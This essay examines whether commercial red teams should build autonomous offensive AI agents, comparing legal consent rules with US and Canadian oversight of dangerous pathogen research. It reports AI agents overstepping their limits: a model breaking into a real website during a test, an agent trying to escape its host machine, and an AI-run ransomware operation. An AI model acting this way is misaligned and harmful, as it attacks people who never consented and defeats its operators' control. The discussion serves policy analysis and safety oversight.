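# Should commercial red teams be allowed to build autonomous offensive AI agents?

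## What commercial red teams do and what an autonomous offensive agent is

A commercial red team is a private firm hired to attack a client's computer systems and find weak points for the client to repair. For most of the trade's decades-long history, people carried out the attacks with help from software, but in the past few years firms have begun to hand the attack itself to AI models. An autonomous offensive agent is an AI program that examines a target, chooses an action, tries it, and uses the result to choose the next one, without a person approving each step. An agent that can break into a consenting client's network could in principle break into anyone else's. Some people conclude that governments should license the firms that build such agents, or confine the strongest agents to a few vetted users. Others think ordinary criminal and contract law is enough. Governments have faced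 a similar problem with life-science research whose results someone could turn into a weapon, and their rules for laboratories are one possible model for software.

### From contract to report

A red team's basic product is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. It starts with a contract, because the testers will do things that would be crimes without the client's consent. The contract sets the scope, meaning which systems the testers may and may not touch. It also sets the rules of engagement, which cover the hours of testing, how much traffic the testers may send, which methods the client rules out, and whom to phone when something breaks.

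The barrister Richard Hanstock, writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, says that contracts have dealt with most of the risks of this work for three decades. Those contracts were workable partly because human testers used their judgement. A tester slows down by instinct when a server is struggling, whereas an agent needs a coded rule to do so. A tester also knows at the end of a job what he or she created during it, but someone has to reconstruct an agent's work from logs that the agent itself produced.

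Once the contract is signed, the testers explore the target, look for flaws and exploit them, which means using a flaw to do something an outsider should not be able to do, such as reading another customer's records. They then write a report that gives each finding's severity (often on a standard scale from 0 to 10), the evidence for it, the steps to reproduce it, and advice on how to fix it. Clients often ask for a short second test to confirm that the fixes worked.

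British financial regulators run a more elaborate version, known in the trade as threat-led penetration testing. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participating firms, divides the exercise into four phases. First, the firm settles the scope and hires its providers. Second, an intelligence provider works out who might attack the firm and how. Third, a testing provider plans and carries out an attack. The last phase covers repairs, a debrief and follow-up by supervisors. The regulator takes part throughout, and the Bank of England's supervisory arm and the Financial Conduct Authority agree which firms to ask for a test. One industry therefore already has official oversight of penetration tests, though that oversight is meant to make firms safer, not to control the tools.

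### Scanners, attack tools and agents

Security firms were selling automated products long before autonomous AI agents. A vulnerability scanner, such as Nessus, checks a system for signs of weakness and lists them. It normally does not exploit them, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish scanning from penetration testing. A human-run attack tool, such as Metasploit, can launch ready-made attacks from a curated library, but a person picks the attack and the target.

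In an agent, an AI model chooses each step. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands it writes and feeds the output back. This lets the agent pursue a line of attack that nobody scripted. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells such an agent and describes a case in which three weaknesses in one application together gave access to the customer database. A scanner might have rated one of them as medium and left it in a queue with hundreds of others, and it would probably have raised no alert for the other two.

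Happe and colleagues argue that older tools were limited in three ways and that agents loosen all three limits at once. People could list everything an older tool might do, its settings restricted the damage, and few people had the skill to use it. Each limit had failed before, but only one at a time. Metasploit, for instance, let many more people carry out attacks, but its operators still chose the targets and worked from a fixed set of methods. When only one limit fails, the others can compensate, but Happe and colleagues think this no longer holds for agents. Their argument is good on the first two limits. The third depends heavily on how a firm distributes its agent, because a firm that keeps the program on its own servers and checks its customers still decides who uses it.

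Autonomy also comes in degrees. Some products require a person to approve each action, and others ask for approval only once, at the start. Happe and colleagues point out that these approvals help an honest operator prevent accidents but don't stop a dishonest one, who can approve an attack on a stranger.

Agents are also harder to write rules for because much of their ability comes from the model inside, which is easy to change. Cochise, a research prototype that the same paper discusses, succeeded 16 to 25 times as often once newer models arrived around November 2025. XBOW, a company that sells an offensive agent, advertises that it benchmarks the available models, sends each task to the best one and swaps when a better one appears. An inspector who examined such a product in the spring would learn little about what its customers were running by the autumn.

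### The market in 2026

XBOW's business is about the clearest example of commercial red teaming by autonomous agents. The customer points the platform at its web applications and supplies any documents, passwords or source code it chooses to share. A coordinating program decides what to test and in what order, and directs thousands of agents at the target in parallel. Separate validators check that each break-in can be reproduced, and the platform tests again after the customer has made a repair. XBOW writes in its sales listing that "no human drives the attack," but the customer sets the scope, the testing hours and how far the agents may go to demonstrate damage. The customer can also pause a test at any time and require a person to approve the first run. Software that XBOW calls a safety judge reviews every action before the agents take it.

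XBOW advertises on its page that in one engagement its agents found 530 endpoints (addresses at which an application accepts requests) where the client's team had expected 15 to 30. This bears on consent, because a client that does not know what it has exposed will have trouble specifying which parts the testers may attack.

AWS put its AWS Security Agent on general sale on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026). Amazon has since made it part of a larger service and renamed it Continuum for penetration testing. It can test applications in AWS's own cloud, in a competitor's cloud or on the customer's premises. AWS charges $50 for each hour the agent works and estimates that a typical test takes 24 such hours, or $1,200. It reports that some customers saved up to 70–90% compared with manual testing, which would imply a manual price between $4,000 and $12,000. These are the vendor's own figures, but even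 if they overstate the savings, the agent clearly costs less than manual testing. Since August, customers have been able to cap the agent's hours or set no limit (AWS, 2026).

Amazon requires the customer to prove that it owns the internet domain it wants to test, either by adding a record to the domain's settings or by uploading a file, rather than negotiating a scope over the phone. This is a sensible technical check of consent, though control of a domain name does not settle who owns every machine and outside service behind it. The customer rents the agent and runs the test itself, so the arrangement does not quite fit the old picture of a red team as a firm of specialists working for a client.

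Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) tests how dangerous AI models are, and its clients include the laboratories that make them. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes controlled simulations that test both a model's potential for misuse in hacking and its resistance to attackers. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government among those the company has worked with, and reports $80 million in funding. To run these tests, Irregular has to get as much offensive ability out of a model as it can. It does so in evaluation environments, which are networks meant to be sealed off from the internet.

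These three companies are not typical of the trade. The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from a study of threat-led testing by CREST, an industry body that accredits security-testing firms. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the study in late November. CREST surveyed 26 providers, with a focus on financial services, and found that 81% use AI beyond the experimental stage, most often for reporting and assessment and next most often for reconnaissance. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the questions about who may authorise execution lets AI carry out testing activities autonomously, but one commercial provider does.

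With only 26 respondents, 81% means 21 firms, and one firm changing its answer would move the result by almost four points. The result of zero out of 11 is weaker still, because even if CREST had drawn the 11 at random, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with nearly a quarter of all such providers allowing autonomous execution. The study also covers a cautious part of the market, since a firm that tests banks under regulatory supervision has more to lose from a runaway program than one that tests web shops. The study is good evidence of reluctance among regulated testers, but it provides little evidence of how many autonomous agents are in use elsewhere.

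Other answers that Pogorelec reports help explain part of the reluctance. Asked about the risks of delivering a test, 68% put control over scope and operations among their top three, and 62% thought that autonomous actions clearly require the client's explicit approval. But if a person must approve each step, the simulated attack slows down, and the client may overestimate how fast its defenders would catch a real one. The pressure to let agents act without step-by-step approval will grow if criminals use agents that already do.

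### What current agents can do

The strongest public evidence on capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Eight months later AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much harder simulation. Unlike earlier practice networks, called ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

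GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin adds that the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

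The test conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, so a member of the public would not get the same performance. The simulation had no security team watching it, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing defenders seem to matter most for the comparison with commercial work, because fifteen hours is a long time to move around inside a company unnoticed, and clients often pay to find out whether anyone would notice. The head start means that the score of 12 out of 12 somewhat overstates performance against the network as designed. Neither the missing defenders nor the head start explains the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

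Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more mixed picture. It describes 226 challenges against real, current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest band, and Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets. This is slightly at odds with the classification of both Astra models as "Critical", the top cyber level in OpenAI's own safety framework, which AISI thinks its results support. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems with no human help, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a broad goal. Irregular's result counts against the first. Zero Energy is evidence for the second, and an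 attacker can break into a network through a chain of modest mistakes even when each product in it is sound.

These models give a commercial red team capabilities somewhere between those of the public version and those of the version AISI tested, depending on how much the laboratory unlocks for it.

### What the law requires

A regulator could intervene when a firm builds an agent, when it uses the agent on a client, or when it sells access to the agent or releases the program. Organizations often do only some of these things. A bank's own security staff might build an agent and never sell it. XBOW sells the use of its agent as a service, and university researchers have published agents for anyone to download.

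Current law mainly governs how offensive tools are used, and the test is whether that use is authorised. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. In Britain, Hanstock explains, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends on whether the person who causes a computer to perform a function has authority to do so, and section 17(5) protects a person who has it. The European Union's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish serious cases of intentional access "without right", and the owner's authorisation ordinarily provides that right. In all three places, therefore, consent makes a penetration test lawful, and the basic rule is the same whether a person or a program types the commands.

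In all three, a firm may generally write a scaffold, connect it to a model and run it against its own machines without a permit from any public authority. None of the three has a general licensing requirement for testers like Singapore's. CREST's new accreditation for AI-enabled testing is voluntary. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it has its first ten providers.

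There are exceptions, mostly concerning intent and supply. Section 3A of the British Act makes it an offence to make a hacking tool intending it to be used for a computer crime. Supplying one is an offence even if the supplier only believes such use is likely, so an agent's seller can be liable more easily than its builder. The EU directive likewise requires member states to outlaw making or selling programs designed mainly for computer crime if the maker or seller intends that use, and neither rule covers an honest red team.

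Export controls can restrict honest firms too. Happe and colleagues note that intrusion software is a controlled item under both the EU's Regulation 2021/821 and a 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on trade in arms and sensitive technology. A firm that needed no permission to build its agent may therefore need a licence to send it to a customer abroad. Security researchers objected that the Wassenaar wording would hinder routine work such as reporting flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt the wording as first written, and the participating states later narrowed it. It is less clear how these controls apply to a company that keeps its agent at home and sells foreign customers only the use of it.

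The consent rule does not clearly cover agents. Parliament wrote the 1990 Act for human decision-makers, and Hanstock considers it unsettled whether a customer's authorisation of a firm covers actions that the firm's agent chose for itself. It is also uncertain whether the firm can pass its authorisation on to another company's testing platform. No reported British case addresses either point. Firms have started to add contract warranties that the authorisation covers autonomous activity, but no court has tested the wording, and a contract between two parties cannot authorise an attack on a third. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's account of one such attack, in which a model broke into a real website during an Irregular test after mistaking the site for part of the exercise.

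## How dual-use life-science research is overseen

Consent makes a penetration test lawful, but the people whom an escaped germ might infect never consented to the laboratory research that made it more dangerous. Governments therefore try to review some life-science research before it begins. The United States has done this for more than a decade, mostly by attaching conditions to federal research funding, and it rewrote its rules in 2026.

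### From the Fink report to the 2025 order

The American rules go back to a 2004 National Research Council report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after its committee's chair. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) recount in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* that the committee set out the risks of "dual use" research and recommended reviewing "experiments of concern". The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, then helped to establish the term dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

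Two federal policies set procedures for overseeing dual-use research of concern (DURC). The 2012 policy, issued during a dispute over publishing studies of H5N1 bird flu, required funding agencies to review their own portfolios for DURC. The 2014 policy required universities and other research institutions to identify it and manage the risk. Both covered only experiments that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and might produce one of seven listed results, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment. Scientists could usually tell from the two lists whether a proposal was covered, but dangerous experiments on unlisted germs fell outside the rules.

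In 2017 the White House added guidance on research that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Such research is the riskier end of gain-of-function research, a loose term for work that gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Biologists also use the term for routine genetic methods, as Gillum and colleagues point out, so two people arguing about it may have different experiments in mind. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed the riskiest proposals that came to it for funding. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that HHS shared the number and risks of these projects with other federal bodies but did not always share key information with the public.

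A May 2024 policy put DURC and pandemic pathogens under one set of rules and extended DURC oversight well beyond the 15 agents. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, said the new scope covered every pathogen in its highest risk group and most of those in the next highest.

Universities spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy but never used it. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy on 7 May, according to *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research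 Service, 2025). In July the Congressional Research Service still considered it unclear whether the older policies applied instead.

Because NIH applied a broad definition quickly and accepted no requests for exceptions, its suspension stopped work that few critics of gain-of-function research had complained about. In June 2025 the agency announced that it would end support for some foreign projects and suspend the rest. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, puts the number of paused projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. That is a tiny share of NIH's grants, but tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is not what most people picture when they worry about a laboratory starting a pandemic. The article also mentions paused antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen.

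### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. It also prohibits funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", or by foreign institutions and individuals the government lists as being of concern. Before funding other foreign research that could threaten public health or national security, an agency must assess the threat and the local oversight.

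Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or run a substantial risk of doing so:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it hardier or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a population more susceptible to it;
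7. recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

The first outcome includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which might affect public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

The seven outcomes are almost word for word those of the 2012 policy. Under the older rules, a project with a listed agent and a listed outcome went to review and usually continued under a plan to limit the risk. Such a project now gets no federal money. The new rules also drop the list of agents. HHS's press release *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the new approach as based on the potential consequences of research, not on "a limited list of pathogens".

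An agency may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, the category between banned work and ordinary research, after a special review. Work is ineligible for funding if the risk of a listed outcome is substantial, needs review if experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and goes ahead as usual if they would think it technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no numbers for these likelihoods, so two competent committees could easily classify the same project differently.

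Officials and scientists disagree about how much this matters. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, as saying that it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many of the scientists affected, objects more strongly, arguing in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down such broadly defined research will hamper the response to future outbreaks.

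There is some evidence that vague wording causes problems in practice. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to review the policy that was about to take effect. Participants complained of undefined terms and missing instructions, and expected institutions to interpret the policy differently. One said that the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". The organizers invited participants through professional networks, and nobody had yet implemented the policy, so the workshop is evidence of how these participants understood it rather than how it worked. But the 2024 policy at least included lists of agents to fall back on, while the 2026 policy leaves more to judgement, and mistakes now have more serious consequences.

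The policy does not currently prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity takes part. The rules begin to apply when someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor artificial intelligence in biology.

### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory wants NIH money to find out why some patients with a bacterial lung infection respond poorly to treatment. One part of the plan might produce a strain that resists a useful drug, although nobody on the team wants to make a more dangerous germ.

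Before applying, the lead scientist must decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. In this case the right answer is probably "potential". The scientist then writes an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the university's review committee, which must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate, and the university attests that it has checked the scientist's answer.

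NIH makes its own check, partly to catch risky work that applicants have missed or hidden. If it is interested in funding the project, it asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must explain how the team will change its experiments to avoid producing a prohibited result. Both documents go to a new federal government-wide review body, whose members are to come from fields including microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 if the work is urgent for national security or a declared emergency.

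The "independent third-party review body" is only partly independent. Federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it, though it is separate from the program that wants to fund the project. It makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The policy is also unclear about mitigation plans. It allows agencies to fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, but it defines the mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. The drafters presumably meant that the plan should remove the danger and not merely contain it, but the policy does not say so explicitly.

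If NIH funds the project, the scientist must follow the plan, and the university committee must review it at least once a year. If a later result suggests that a strain may have gained the prohibited kind of drug resistance, the scientist must stop at once and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours.

A scientist who fails to recognize and report such a result may lose their current federal funding, as may their university, and both may become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The same penalties apply to a false statement at the application stage. The review body may check up to a quarter of all "no" answers at random each year, but the policy sets no minimum. Five years without federal money would come close to ruining a university that depends on research grants, so such a university would probably discourage borderline projects long before a reviewer saw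 them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, quoted by Huxiu, thinks the policy is meant to have that chilling effect.

This procedure was slow to start. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish their own guidance, and another gives them 180. Counted from the date of the policy, the shorter period ended on 17 November 2026 and the longer one ends on 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 cannot enter the new process until both the guidance and the review body are in place, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused in September.

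### Who has to comply

Nearly all of this oversight depends on federal money. If a company pays for the same experiment at the same university, the university must still check the work against the definitions and report it once a year to its main federal funder of life science, but neither the funding ban nor the outside review applies. The government only "strongly encourages" a company that takes no federal money to set up similar procedures. It warns that failing to do so may count against the company in later applications for grants and contracts, but a start-up with private investors can accept that risk.

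The U.S. Government acknowledges this gap in a footnote to the policy, which says that stopping all American organizations from doing or funding dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation. The White House had ordered a strategy for privately funded work, with a draft law to fill any gaps in its powers, by the beginning of November 2025. More than eight months after that deadline, the new policy offered a working group to explore the options.

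The gap exists mostly for legal convenience. An agency can attach conditions to a grant under powers it already has, but it needs an act of Congress to bind someone who never applied for one. The same limit applies to the rest of American laboratory oversight. In August, NIH (2026) proposed to extend its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to work with naturally occurring germs that cause human disease, but those rules would still be a condition of its funding. Even the bills on gain-of-function research mostly cover only federally funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists three (S. 738, S. 854 and H.R. 1864) that would ban such federally funded research or put it under independent review.

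The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program. Select agents are germs and toxins that the government regards as severe threats to people, animals or crops. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers one must comply with the regulations, including private companies that take no government funding. A laboratory must register, its staff must pass a federal security check, and inspectors can visit. Certain experiments need approval in advance. Violations can carry criminal penalties.

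The select agent rules apply only to listed agents, which makes them easy to understand and fairly easy to enforce. But they don't cover a laboratory that does something alarming with an unlisted agent.

### The horsepox case

In January 2018 a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta, in Canada, published a paper describing how it had made live horsepox virus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature, and it is not known to be a serious danger to people. But critics worried that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out.

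American rules did not apply to a privately funded Canadian laboratory. They would have done little even if Evans had worked in the United States with a federal grant, because horsepox was neither a select agent nor one of the 15 agents covered by the DURC policies.

The 2026 policy would change the answer for a federal grant. Recreating an extinct agent is one of the seven outcomes. The policy's definition of harmful consequences includes "an information hazard", meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm, so the germ itself need not be dangerous. A reviewer could therefore refuse a new horsepox project because it might help someone make smallpox. If Tonix paid an American university to do the work, however, the university would have to report the project but could carry on. If Tonix did the work in its own laboratory and took no federal money, the policy would not require it to report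 anything.

### The gap in DNA-synthesis screening

Evans's team bought its DNA from a company, as most laboratories do. Suppliers are therefore an obvious place for a check, and they began checking orders themselves. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private organizations began working on ways to prevent misuse, and by the middle of that decade they had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The software compares an order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. A careful supplier also checks who the customer is.

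The federal government at first only recommended that DNA suppliers screen their orders. In 2024 it made buying DNA from suppliers that screen a condition of life-science funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out. The executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement framework within 90 days, and the White House issued one on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

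The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for a law on DNA screening, describes the new federal rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems, so the government no longer has to rely on suppliers' assurances. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorized. The rules come fully into force in October 2027, and the penalties are like those for gain-of-function research, including up to five years without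 federal funding.

A supplier that does not screen can still legally sell to private buyers. NTI observes that a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This puts suppliers that screen at a disadvantage, which helps explain why several of them want a law that would also bind their competitors. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter supporting such a law, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

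Two bipartisan bills are before Congress. The Senate's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, whoever is paying, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist. The piece also mentions a similar bill in California. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and has gone to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Neither has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI hopes that sponsors will combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

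Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that an American law might lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their American customers, without any treaty. She also warns that the industry could gain too much influence over the rules. That is a fair worry, because the firms asking for regulation would help to shape it.

However, screening would probably not have stopped the horsepox project. It is meant to keep dangerous sequences away from customers who have no good reason to want them, and a well-known virologist at a university with a vaccine contract would pass most checks. Someone other than the screener has to decide whether an experiment should happen at all.

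### A licence for every laboratory: Canada

Canada regulates the laboratory instead of the grant, so a company with private money has the same duties as a university with a government grant. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, passed in 2009 and fully in force since December 2015, anyone who makes, keeps, handles or imports a human pathogen above the lowest risk group needs a licence, unless an exemption applies. The Public Health Agency of Canada issues the licences and inspects the laboratories, and breaking the Act is a crime. People who handle the most dangerous agents also need a security clearance. An organization applying for a research licence must explain how it will identify and manage risks, including misuse.

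Canada's requirements rise with the danger of the germ, so an ordinary teaching laboratory faces lighter controls than one that studies Ebola. The requirements apply regardless of who funds the work, whereas in the United States some research escapes oversight because of its funding source. Participants in a workshop run by Gillum and colleagues feared that strict rules for federal grantees would push risky research into less regulated places. A scientist in Canada cannot avoid the rules by switching to private money, but could still move abroad.

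Evans's laboratory nevertheless made the horsepox virus in Canada. Before he began, Evans told the Canadian authorities, who had jurisdiction over the laboratory, about the project and asked for their approval. The World Health Organization's advisory committee on smallpox research, which heard about the work in 2016, noted that those authorities may not have fully appreciated its significance.

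## The case for allowing it under consent, contract and liability

Some security practitioners expect an office that approves hacking tools to work no better than Canada's licensing system, which did not stop the horsepox project. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) collects arguments from both sides, including the complaint that regulators are "notorious for misunderstanding technical intricacies". People who take this view would leave offensive agents to ordinary law, under which the client consents, a contract sets the limits, and the firm is liable for any damage.

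Supporters argue that attackers already use autonomous agents, so a client that wants to know how well its defences would work needs to test them against one. They say skilled testers are too scarce and expensive to do all this work by hand. In their view, the client's consent makes the attack lawful, and because criminals ignore the law, a ban on building agents would take them away only from people who use them with permission.

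The fullest version of this argument comes from XBOW, which sells such an agent and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Privacy International, a campaign group, has nothing to sell. Its *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* defends hacking tools in general, on the ground that a successful ethical hack is "a counter proof to corporate claims of security".

### A test that matches the threat

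In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an AI model for 80–90% of the tactical work in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations. The next day Waisman (2025), XBOW's head of security, wrote in *Autonomous Offense IRL* that XBOW had a responsibility to let customers "safely replicate and emulate the attacks that AI-enabled adversaries will soon be using". He doubted that a capable state group would rely on a commercial model whose maker was monitoring its use, and thought it naive to assume that such groups had not built their own. That was a guess, but there is now better evidence that attackers have agents. Happe and colleagues cite a ransomware operation, documented in July 2026, that an AI model carried out entirely by itself.

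Also in July, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of the major banks it supervises, warning that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and asking for action plans by 31 October. XBOW's *The European Central Bank Just Made Autonomous Offensive Security a Board-Level Problem* complains that the ECB told banks to patch faster and monitor better but not how to check whether their defences would work, and argues that "the testing methodology has to match the threat model."

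This is right if the client wants to know whether its staff would notice and stop an attack that moves at machine speed. It is less convincing if the client mainly wants a list of flaws to repair, since a flaw is the same whoever finds it. The central bank was also more cautious than XBOW. It told banks to deploy AI-based scanning tools only after thoroughly assessing the risks, and with safeguards and human oversight. XBOW takes this as a warning about scanners that produce too many false alarms. But an agent can do more damage than a scanner, so the warning seems to apply at least as much to XBOW's product.

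Penetration testers are scarce. Happe and colleagues cite an estimate that the world lacks 4.7 million cybersecurity workers, though most of those would not be penetration testers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 54 papers that introduced offensive agents, and 39 of them (72%) said the agents would ease the shortage of testers or widen access to security. Ziegler (2026), XBOW's head of AI, says in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* that in 2024 the company's agents took 28 minutes to match an experienced tester's 40-hour assessment. That is XBOW's own comparison, but the price of AWS's agent also suggests that automated tests can reach clients who could not afford a human team.

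Cheap tests are less useful to a client that can't fix the flaws they find. Writing about the older debate over attack tools, Miessler similarly worries in *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control* that most people have no security team to act on the lessons. A small firm might buy a cheap test and have nobody to read the report.

### Rules that bind only the law-abiding

scriptjunkie's outline also includes the best-known objection to controls on hacking tools. If the law lets professional testers keep the tools, criminals will get hold of them anyway, and the controls end up "only restricting blue teams", the trade's name for defenders. If the law makes no exception for testers, they can't show clients how a real attack would go.

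Happe and colleagues accept much of this. They write that regulation cannot constrain criminals, that it moves slowly, and that strict rules in one country push work into others. They still want governments to require human oversight of agents at regulated companies, where existing cybersecurity laws in the EU and the United States already give officials some power. They think a rule can be worth having even if it reaches only law-abiding firms, because those firms also have accidents.

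Another problem with the objection is that a criminal who can't build a good agent might steal, copy or rent one from a firm that can. A rule that makes the firm guard its agent would affect that criminal even if the criminal ignored it. The outline is based on the assumption that tools will leak from testers to criminals, which is a reason to care how testers store them. The objection is strong only to the extent that attackers don't need the work of honest builders. If they can build equally good agents from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, controls on commercial red teams will achieve little.

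Happe and Cito have shifted on this question. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) released their prototype agent and its logs, partly because criminals were already using language models and "we cannot contain their threat anymore". In 2026 Happe and Cito, now writing with Wachter, still favoured open-weight models in general, but they advised anyone making a model with offensive abilities to keep its weights closed, offer it through a monitored service and check who the customers are. Criminals were still using AI, but the models had become much better at hacking, so it mattered more which ones criminals could get.

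### What the trade offers instead of permits

Supporters of ordinary law want the client and the firm to agree on how the agents are controlled. XBOW's *Ethical Considerations in AI-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) advises clients to approve each test in writing and to list, alongside the usual scope and rules of engagement, any third-party systems that the agents must leave alone. It also recommends that clients keep logs, decide beforehand who can stop the test and which actions need a person's approval, and settle liability in the contract.

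An agent may break these terms even though two companies have signed them. Armadin, a start-up that also builds offensive agents, found that one of its agents tried to break out of the machine hosting a basic exercise because the answer might be on the system behind it. "The thing's relentless," its co-founder Evan Peña said in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). He said the company had to learn to add guardrails and rules of engagement.

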